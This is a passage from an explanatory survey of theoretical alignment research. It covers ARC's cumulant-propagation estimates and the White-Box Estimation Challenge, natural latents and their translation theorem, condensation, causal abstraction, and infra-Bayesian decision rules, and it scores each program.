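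The method has four steps.

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and the rest are 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. This step is exact. For example, if a neuron computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, its variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.
3. Apply the nonlinear function. Write it as a sum of Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1 and so on), which suit bell curves, and use the first few terms to calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
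4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then multiply by the last set of weights and return the means.

All the error enters at step 3. Suppose two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r before a ReLU function replaces their negative values with zero. Their covariance afterward is r/4 + r²/(4π) plus much smaller terms. If r is 0.1, the first term gives 0.0250, close to the true value of 0.0258. But a single neuron's variance is the case where r is 1, for which the first term gives 0.25 and the true value is 0.34.

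Correlations between different neurons shrink as a network gets wider, so a short sum becomes more accurate. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so Wu and colleagues calculate variances and similar higher-order quantities more exactly. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. For a network of width n, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, but the number of cumulants grows as nᴷ. At width 256 there are about 17 million third-order cumulants. Storing them in compressed form reduces the computation by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

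### Results on wide random networks

A sampler needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations on a network n neurons wide, so the total number of operations is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can reach the same error, on average over random networks, with a number of operations proportional to n/ε². For a network 1,000 neurons wide, this is a thousand times fewer operations, apart from a constant factor that depends on the depth and could be large.

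The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, polynomial nonlinear functions, and a fairly small target error (ε² no larger than about 1/n²). Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proof to other functions. In their experiments, which used ReLU, they compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion runs.

With 4 hidden layers and width 256, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. With 8, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. These comparisons measure compute by counting arithmetic operations. The practical advantage is smaller for now, because operations that make up a small fraction of that count take most of the current code's running time.

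Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. If so, the limit on the error depends on depth relative to width.

The rare-event test replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. With compute for 5,695 runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero once that probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The third-order method's typical error was still under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. This is the most relevant result for safety, although the "event" is only a random network producing a large number.

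Since the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, it can also replace sampled losses in gradient descent. Wu and colleagues used it to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the smaller network learns, because its weights are no longer random.

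### A public contest

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms for the same problem. A contestant's program receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must return each neuron's average value. According to AIcrowd, the score is the squared error in the last layer times the share of the compute budget used, and lower is better. The share is given a minimum value so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little compute. The final ranking uses networks that contestants haven't seen.

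The first main phase offered $50,000 in prizes, including $10,000 for the best algorithmic ideas. The second offered $100,000, including $20,000 for ideas. Most of the money was for the best scores. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. For the ideas prizes, however, ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models.

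ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. It said before the contest that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the width at 256 and the depth at 32 layers, four times as deep as in the warm-up round. The compute budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs.

Sampling did best under these conditions. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), written by a participant, surveyed the methods that contestants had published by mid-August, and improved forms of sampling led the list. Many used the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. Several teams replaced random directions with 66,048 evenly spread ones. In one team's tests, this reduced the squared error to about a third of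 what ordinary sampling gave.

*A technique census of Phase 1* reports that another participant, hyojun_kwon, measured ARC's own version of the third-order method and found that its advantage fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

These accounts come from participants and cover only what they chose to publish. One contestant counted 864 submissions with better scores than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. A final rescoring removed two entries with implausibly low errors, and the author of the new top entry had not published a method. But the organizers give a similar account in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), which reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

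The organizers then made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with the stated aim of making cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the 4-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had done well.

In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described a third-order method that scored roughly 200 times better than the kinds of sampling that had led Phase 1. The method was then in about tenth place. ARC's published algorithm would have used 3.7 times the compute budget, so 504aldo compressed the contributions of earlier layers. An approximation to the fourth-order cumulants, with one fitted number per layer, then halved the error. 504aldo is one person, who directed the work while Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code. The leaders had not published their methods, and 504aldo could only guess how they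 worked.

### How much the depth problem matters

The Phase 1 results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns a fixed depth as width grows. jamesrahenry tested this by comparing a simple analytic method with plain sampling at equal compute. The depth at which sampling became more accurate rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. At the Phase 1 dimensions the two methods were about equally accurate. That comparison allowed only about 512 sampling runs, whereas the contest allowed 65,000. More runs make sampling more accurate, but an analytic method that tracks a fixed set of cumulants can't use the extra compute.

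The results count against the stronger claim that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator at least as good as sampling. Deep, narrow random networks are about as simple as neural networks get, and Wu and colleagues list them among their open problems. But six weeks of competition can't show that no such estimator exists, especially because the best entries are secret.

A contestant called trim_qewas gave an analytic estimator the true means and covariances at every layer. According to jamesrahenry, this would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than the best valid published entry, at about 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. This is some evidence that means and covariances contain enough information to do well at depth 32, and that the difficulty comes from errors in calculating them, which build up from layer to layer. The result is encouraging for ARC, though nobody has found a way to stop the buildup.

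Phase 2 is good evidence that outsiders can understand ARC's method and improve it substantially. It is weaker evidence that the method works in general, because the organizers chose dimensions that suited it. Neither phase tested trained networks.

### Trained networks

Training creates the dependencies between neurons that make a network useful, and a method that treats the weights as random will miss them. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part, which cumulant propagation could handle.

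The clearest test on trained language models came earlier, in the Alignment Research Center's first empirical paper, released in 2024. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two approaches to estimating how often small transformers would rank a particular rare token as the most likely next one.

Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, samples them more often than they naturally occur, and weights the average to correct for this. If a kind of input normally appears once in a million but makes up half the sample, each case gets a weight of two millionths. The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and uses it to estimate the probability of an extreme value. For example, if the rare token's score must be five standard deviations above its average for the model to output that token, a bell curve gives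 a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better of the two. This is mildly discouraging for ARC, since importance sampling has to find examples of the behavior, and there might be dangerous behaviors that no feasible search would find. But the comparison doesn't directly test heuristic arguments, because activation extrapolation also relies on samples and assumes that unseen values follow the same pattern.

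In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, then wrote full proofs of lower limits on the models' accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the weights work, and usually give a weaker limit. They found that a more faithful understanding of the model led to tighter limits. Their main obstacle was small errors without any apparent structure, because a proof must allow for the possibility that these errors all point the same way.

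Heuristic arguments don't assume that all the errors add up in the same direction. Suppose a calculation leaves out 100 terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. A proof has to allow for a total error of 1, but if the signs are independent, the typical error is only 0.1. A heuristic estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong if the signs are related, as they might be in a trained network.

More recent work on trained networks has remained small in scale. The Alignment Research Center has reported progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Wu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues with using covariances to train small image classifiers in 2022, though that work's error analysis went only as far as second-order cumulants.

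ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC counts a network as explained when someone can estimate its loss mechanistically. The largest network ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights. *AlgZoo* argues that understanding networks with a few hundred weights probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand a large language model.

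This work is therefore still very far from current models. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can give GPT-5.6 randomly generated math problems and count how many it solves, but can't predict that rate by analyzing how the model works. He also wrote in August 2026 that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually quick for a formal program.

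### The program's scores

Heuristic arguments score 1 for empirical contact, 1 for modest scope and 2 for closeness to real training. The scores are the same whether the three-year window starts with the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence or with the 2025 goal of matching sampling.

The score for empirical contact is the most debatable. The random-network experiments tested precise predictions that could have failed, and outsiders tested the method in public. Most past formalisms were tested less in their first years. But a score of 2 requires such tests on trained networks, and the evidence there comes from very small models. Someone who counted Gabriel Wu and Hilton's transformer experiments as a test of the program would give it a 2.

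The program's scope is large, because estimators are only one part of ARC's plan. Its parts are separable, since academics could work on estimators for transformers or other systems without joining the rest of the program. But an estimator for random networks has little use by itself, because nobody deploys random networks. If ARC could estimate rare failures in trained models, even roughly, the score would rise to 2 or 3.

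Random MLPs count as simplified neural networks, so they score a 2 for closeness. This is slightly generous, because the theorems apply to a network only before training begins. The *AlgZoo* networks were trained by gradient descent, but ARC has no general method for them yet.

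## Natural latents: when two minds must share a concept

ARC's estimates would rely on a catastrophe detector, and people would have to convey to it what counts as a catastrophe. That is much easier if AI systems' concepts match human ones. Researchers study natural latents to learn when these concepts must match.

People often confuse three ideas. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the empirical claim that many kinds of mind learning in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. The theory of natural latents is a set of theorems giving conditions under which one agent's hidden variable must be a function of another's. The third idea is a hope that researchers will find a suitable concept inside an AI and make it the AI's goal. The theorems would still be true if no real network contained a natural latent. Networks might share the human concept of a tree without anyone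 being able to locate it, and a researcher who located it might still be unable to make an AI pursue it.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains how the mathematics could help with alignment. People care about things like friends and trees, not quantum fields, and they represent those things in their own heads, so an AI that pursues human goals needs some version of the same concepts. Suppose Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them equally well with a large neural network. If a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that account for all the dependence between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, even if nothing in the network looks like a die.

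### The two conditions

A latent variable, such as the bias of the die, is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, seeing one part gives no further help in predicting the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

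Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as an example. Anyone can measure it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas. Once they know it, they can learn almost nothing about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk by studying those in a distant chunk, because repeated collisions have wiped out everything else the chunks had in common.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so the theory measures errors in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, written I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing part i, written H(Λ | Xᵢ). Both are zero for an exact natural latent. *A visual guide to natural latents* explains the conditions in these terms, with pictures of the distributions.

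### A coin that nearly works

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and splits the record into halves. Either half gives the bias to within about 0.02, so the two estimates will be close. Given the true bias, the flips are independent, and one half says nothing more about the other. (It matters that the parts are large. A single flip reveals very little about the bias, so redundancy would fail if every flip were its own part.)

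The bias therefore meets the mediation condition exactly, but it doesn't meet the redundancy condition, because 500 flips can't determine the endless decimals of a real number. So the latent has to be a rounded version of the bias. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the two halves share about 3.4 bits of information. The errors are then approximately as follows.

| Latent | Redundancy error for each half | Mediation error |
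|---|---|---|
| Whether the bias is above or below 1/2 | 0.06 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Which of ten equal intervals contains the bias | 0.4 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Which of fifty equal intervals contains it | 1.8 bits | under 0.1 bits |

With coarse rounding, either half reveals the latent, but most of what the halves share remains unexplained. Fine rounding explains more of it, but then a single half can't reliably reveal the latent. This conflict persists with more flips. With 100,000 flips, either half nearly always identifies the right tenth, but the halves also share information about further decimal places, and the mediation error for ten intervals rises to about 3.4 bits. With good rounding, the three errors add up to roughly one and a half bits however long the record is. They become small only relative to the information the halves share, which keeps growing.

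### A pair of bits with no natural latent

Some data has no natural latent, even approximately. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so a function of X₁ can always equal a function of X₂ only if both functions are constant. A constant latent leaves all 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. Using X₁ as the latent explains all of it, but someone who sees only X₂ still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁. No other function of the two bits has a lower total error.

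Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. They expect the interesting cases to be approximate.

### The translation theorem

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which must satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

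The "if" half has a short proof in the exact case.

1. Fix a value of Bob's latent. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, because his latent mediates.
2. Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), because it is redundant. These two quantities are therefore independent of each other, yet always equal.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of Bob's latent fixes a single value of Alice's.

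For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation because, given X₁, nothing about X₁ is left to depend on X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could have used X₂ instead, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition. Her latent must also satisfy mediation, or she could meet the guarantee with a constant that describes nothing.

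The theorem still holds approximately when the two conditions have small errors. The uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most his mediation error plus her two redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this bound for two batches of 1,000 coin flips, where Alice's latent is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch and Bob's is the coin's bias. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Alice's latent. The bound is therefore about 0.12 bits, so a person who knows the bias and makes the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still informative.

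### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ together, although they can disagree about the rest of the world and may have learned from different data. A superhuman AI would predict many things better than people do, and the theorem gives no guarantee about those things. The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth acknowledges that it can fail when the two agents' probabilities differ slightly.

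His best answer comes from physics. After enough collisions, a person and a superintelligence can both predict a gas only from a few quantities, such as its energy and volume, because tiny uncertainties about the molecules grow exponentially. If many everyday systems are like this, people and AI systems could agree about them however much smarter the AI is. It is unclear how much of what people care about behaves this way.

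The agents must also divide the world into the same two parts, and Bob's latent must account for all the dependence between them. The second condition can be too easy to satisfy. When a language model reads the first half of a text and predicts the second, the activations it computed from the first half contain everything it uses for the prediction, so together they meet the condition. If the other assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that Alice's concept is somewhere in those activations, but there may be millions of them, and the theorem doesn't help anyone find the concept.

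The redundancy condition is strict, as the coin example shows. A looser version lets the latent contain some randomness of its own and requires only that, once someone has seen one part, the other part adds little information about the latent. For the exact bias of the coin, the second half of the record adds about half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell used this version in an earlier paper but found its guarantees much less satisfying. They conjectured that whenever a latent meets the looser conditions, another meets the strict ones with comparable errors.

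*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof of that conjecture in August 2025. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred and Jeremy spent about 20 hours working through the proof before they found a fatal flaw in one step. A year later, Lorell used language models to produce a new, computer-checked proof, which limits the strict errors to 1,771 times the looser ones. Others soon brought the factor below 100, again with AI help, and numerical tests suggest that the best possible factor is close to 2. The looser errors for the coin's bias add up to about one bit, so a factor of 96 allows about 96 bits of error when the two halves share only 3.4 bits. A factor of 2 would allow about 2 bits, which would make the guarantee useful.

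### Looking for natural latents in trained networks

Nobody has published a convincing search for natural latents in a large trained model. The closest attempt seems to be a set of simple checks that Wentworth ran in 2022 on networks that read handwritten digits. Those checks concerned an earlier formulation, which dealt with what information survives over long distances.

This is partly deliberate. In *The Plan*, Wentworth describes two ways to study natural abstraction. One is to start from physical systems and work out which summaries suit them, as temperature suits a gas. The other is to train networks on real-world data and look for regularities in what they represent. He and Lorell have mostly taken the first approach, and Wentworth describes the second as much more open. They have some foundational pieces for it, but none that addresses the central problem of how structure in the environment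 becomes structure in a network. By the end of 2025 their main effort had moved from natural latents to finding the next such tool. When a reader asked about applications, one of the two replied that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused".

There is a reasonable argument for this caution, since a researcher who doesn't know what form a concept takes inside a network can easily measure the wrong thing. But the theory suggests some tests that don't require fully knowing that form. For example, researchers could take data with a known natural latent, such as rolls of a biased die, train several different networks on it, and check whether the activations that mediate between two parts of the data also reveal the bias. Failure would show prospective users that real networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions closely enough, though it would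 not refute the theorem itself.

### Do similar representations count?

Wentworth and Lorell rely instead on indirect evidence for the broader hypothesis. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already singled out most of the things a word could refer to. Researchers have found many interpretable features inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works.

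They also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It says that AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Huh and colleagues compared models by checking which items each one places close together. If a vision model places a photograph of a beach near one of a harbor, a language model should place their captions near each other too. Better language models matched vision models more closely. However, the best match scored only about 0.16, where a perfect match would score 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was high or low.

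Other results are less encouraging. Separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently on later tasks. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on abstract algebra problems. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order. Similarity scores also need careful baselines, since some rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Most large models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so agreement among them is limited evidence about minds in general.

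Philosophical critics question whether the world determines a single set of concepts. Even temperature, the standard example, depends on how coarsely one describes the molecules, and different observers might choose different descriptions. This objection somewhat weakens the claim that physics alone determines which concepts are natural, but it matters less for the theorem, which takes the choice of X₁ and X₂ as given.

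None of this work on similarity tests the theorem, because the comparisons don't check whether a representation mediates between two parts of the data or whether each part reveals it. Two networks could look alike only because their developers trained them the same way. Conversely, two networks could both encode a natural latent but arrange it so differently that every similarity score is low. The representation results modestly support the natural abstraction hypothesis but leave open whether the mathematics is useful.

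### The 2023 critiques

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the research in 2023, after checking their understanding with Wentworth. They thought the topic was important but the theory was much less complete than he had suggested. They raised four objections, some of which later work has answered better than others.

The theorems of the time applied only in infinite limits, such as information that survives over an unlimited distance. But most useful concepts belong to the finite case. For example, the rotation speed of a gear matters to someone nearby but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed and said he had found the finite case harder than expected. The newer theorems apply to finite data with explicit errors, so they largely answer this objection.

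Another objection was that whether information is redundant depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so this information is redundant. But a physicist might instead describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and the distance doesn't reveal the side. Wentworth replied that the world has a preferred division into parts, because physical influences are local and nobody's senses scramble together information from distant places. The reviewers were not convinced, since physicists routinely use descriptions like the center of mass. The 2025 theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that the agents agree on the parts.

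The most serious objection for alignment is that information can be present but impossible to use. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and cryptographers rely on them. If an AI stored a concept after applying such a function, the human concept would still be a function of the AI's, as the theorem guarantees, but nobody could compute it in practice. Wentworth accepted this objection and said in 2023 that it was his main topic at the time. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve it. A trained network probably doesn't encrypt its concepts by accident, but that is a hope about training, which the theorem doesn't address.

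Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth answered that he was trying to find the right theory quickly, and that for the details he was unsure of, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. Three years later their objection is stronger, because the theory is much clearer and major tests have still not appeared.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a blunter review the same year. After questioning Wentworth over a 36-hour journey, he thought the intuitions were good but the technical claims were oversold. When he learned that one theorem needed infinitely many variables, he asked how it could explain the concept of a window: "There are only finitely many windows!" He also objected to a theorem stating that if a short summary of the data exists, the data must have a particular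 simple form. He thought the hard question was why short summaries exist so often, and the theorem assumed them. Wentworth conceded that this was a big gap. He later said they had talked when he was most overconfident about how widely his mathematics applied.

Natural latents fix the problem with windows but not the gap. The translation theorem describes what follows if a natural latent exists, but it gives little reason to expect one for windows, and even less for kindness. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes them as a low-level tool and says that everyday concepts like cars and trees probably require a combination of several. Soares expected the world to contain a great many natural abstractions, and expected the ones a mind uses to depend heavily on its design, training and goals. Readers of *The Plan* have argued that concepts like love and humor may depend on having a human sort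 of mind, so an AI could share every concept people have about gases and gears and still lack the ones most important to human values.

### Condensation and causal abstraction

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has similar aims. Abram Demski introduces it in *Condensation* (2025) by contrasting it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with storing everything compactly. In condensation, someone will later need only part of the stored information, so it also matters how easily they can find that part. *Condensation and relevance* compares this to a library's card catalogue, which shows which books to fetch for a particular purpose.

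*Research directions in condensation* gives an example with several biased dice. The latents are the biases, and each set of observations gives information about some of the dice. An efficient scheme stores each bias once and keeps track of which observations depend on it. This is more flexible than a single natural latent, which every part of the data must reveal. The concept of a tree, for instance, is relevant to some scenes and not to others. Eisenstat proves that, under certain conditions, two agents that organize their data efficiently will have corresponding latents. The theory is young, though, and still needs better examples to which its theorems apply, according to *Research directions in condensation*.

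Causal abstraction is much closer to practical work on trained networks and already has users. A simple causal model counts as a description of a network if changing the network's internals has the effects that the simple model predicts. Geiger (2025) extends the theory and uses it to describe many existing interpretability methods in common terms, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering. Researchers typically have to propose the simple model themselves, whereas they would know from a successful theory of natural latents which concepts to look for, which would be a real advantage.

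### The program's scores

Natural latents score 1 for empirical contact, 1 for modest scope and 0 for closeness to real training. The three-year window starts in late 2023, when Wentworth and Lorell began publishing on natural latents under that name.

The score for empirical contact reflects calculations on coins and dice. A stricter scorer could give 0, because these calculations illustrate the definitions without testing whether any learned system satisfies them. The evidence on similar representations doesn't raise the score, because it would be the same if nobody had defined a natural latent.

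Modest scope gets a 1 because outsiders can use the two conditions without adopting the rest of a very large plan or accepting Wentworth's views about agency. The people who found the flaw in the 2025 proof and improved on its successor worked only on the mathematics. But so far outsiders have studied the theory without using it to analyze an AI system. *Natural abstractions*, a survey of the field, estimates that the whole area has between one and ten full-time researchers. A practical method for finding even one kind of natural latent in a network would justify a 2.

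The theorem scores low on closeness because it describes two agents that have finished learning and leaves out training. Causal influence diagrams survived despite the same score, and natural latents could too, since their two conditions make sense for any model that predicts data. But a researcher can draw a causal influence diagram in an afternoon, while nobody yet has a reliable way to find a natural latent among a network's activations.

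## Infra-Bayesianism: guarantees for agents whose models are wrong

Infra-Bayesianism concerns an agent that is still learning, in a world that none of its models describes correctly, whereas the theory of natural latents describes agents that have finished learning and make the same predictions.

A Bayesian agent considers only a fixed list of hypotheses about its environment. If the true environment is on the list, which learning theorists call the realizable case, a classic theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions will eventually match what it observes. In the non-realizable case, the true environment is not on the list, so the guarantee does not apply, as with Laplace's rule on coin flips that came in ever longer runs.

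*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that the truth will almost always be missing from an agent's hypotheses. An agent can't use a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has, and an exact description of the real world would take far more. The agent's hardware is part of the world, so a complete model of the world would have to contain a complete model of the agent. The same difficulty arises when others can predict the agent. If Alice has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Alice, because it would include a perfect model of himself. Kosoy has said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

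One reader objected that an agent can sometimes identify a rule that it can't compute. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and reports the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the agent can tell which function it is by querying a single fully connected network. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody can write down a list of hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn from and that includes an exact description of the universe. This seems right for agents in the physical world, though an agent in a simple game may not have this problem.

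### A bet against a predictor

The same post shows how a Bayesian agent can lose money on bets that look favorable. Bob thinks yes and no are equally likely answers to each of two questions. A predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask. Bob can then bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet.

But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and whenever possible, it asks a question that Bob will get wrong. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. He could avoid this by believing that his bets influence the answers, but that is a strange belief about cause and effect.

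An infra-Bayesian agent judges each bet by the worst way Omega might choose, instead of assigning a probability to each way. Every bet then has a negative value, while refusing to bet is worth zero, so the agent refuses.

### Credal sets and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel replace the single probability distribution with a credal set, a set of distributions among which the agent can't justify choosing. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian. The agent picks the action

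a* = argmaxₐ min_{P∈K} E_P[r(a, o)],

where K is the credal set, o is the outcome, and r(a, o) is the reward for taking action a when the outcome is o. In words, the agent finds the lowest expected reward that each action could have under any distribution in the set, then takes the action for which this figure is highest.

Suppose one option succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, another succeeds with probability 0.5, and success is worth 1. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.4 and 0.5, and takes the second option. A Bayesian agent has to choose a distribution over the range. If it considers every value equally likely, the first option is worth 0.65 on average, so it takes that one. The infra-Bayesian agent gives up a possible gain for a higher guaranteed minimum.

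The decision rule is much older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whether on red or on black. No single probability explains this, because a low chance of red means a high chance of black. A credal set in which the chance of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6 does explain it, since a bet that pays $100 on either color is then worth $40 in the worst case. Such an agent can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose the color, which gives it a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

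Infra-Bayesianism adds a theory of how to learn which credal sets are correct. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action, so it describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day. The average number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, and the split between beach and cinema trips changes unpredictably. The algorithm can learn this average from experience and choose timings that work acceptably well for the worst split.

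### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. A predictor has already put money in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. An agent that reasons only about what its choice can cause will take both, because the contents are already fixed.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Its agent compares whole policies, and the prediction depends on the policy. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. Taking one box is better whenever the accuracy is above 55%.

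The general theory can reach this answer less directly, through what Kosoy and Appel call the Nirvana trick. An imaginary adversary makes the prediction and tries to minimize the agent's reward, but the agent receives the largest possible reward if its action contradicts the prediction. The adversary therefore always predicts correctly, and the agent gets $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both. (This simple version assumes that the agent doesn't randomize.) The trick turns a problem about prediction into an ordinary worst-case problem, which the agent can in principle learn about by facing it repeatedly.

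Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, also recommends taking one box, so Newcomb's problem alone isn't a reason to prefer infra-Bayesianism. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers other puzzles where evidential reasoning fails. Its optimality theorem requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that rewards can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

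### Why the agent must remember what did not happen

Worst-case reasoning creates a problem when the agent learns something. Suppose an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $90. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, then bets on red or blue and wins $90 if the bet is correct.

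Before the draw, the plan to bet on blue is worth $60, because the agent wins on all 60 blue and yellow balls. The plan to bet on red is worth $30 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls, so the agent should plan to bet on blue.

Now suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution in its credal set by Bayes' rule. Red still wins at least a third of the time, so it is worth at least $30. But there might be no blue balls, so blue is worth $0 in the worst case. The agent switches to red and abandons the better plan, even though that plan already accounted for the ball not being yellow.

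The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by attaching a number b, called the offset, to each distribution P. After observing an event L, the agent updates the pair as follows:

(P, b) → (P restricted to L, b + the expected reward from the cases where L did not happen).

It then rescales the results, which doesn't change which action is best. In the example, a distribution with y yellow balls gets an offset of y dollars. Betting on blue is worth (60 − y) + y, or $60, under every distribution. Betting on red is worth 30 + y, which can be as low as $30, so the agent keeps to its plan and bets on blue.

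When there is only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. Kosoy's 2023 overview of her program, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, notes that the rule is equivalent to one the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described. Oddly, the agent's bet depends on a prize it can no longer win, because without this dependence the agent would not always keep to its plans.

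### The regret bounds

The main theorems concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option, called an arm, and sees the outcome. Infra-Bayesian regret compares the learner's reward with the best reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Ordinary regret compares it with the best possible reward, a harder standard that in some settings no learner can meet in a reasonable time.

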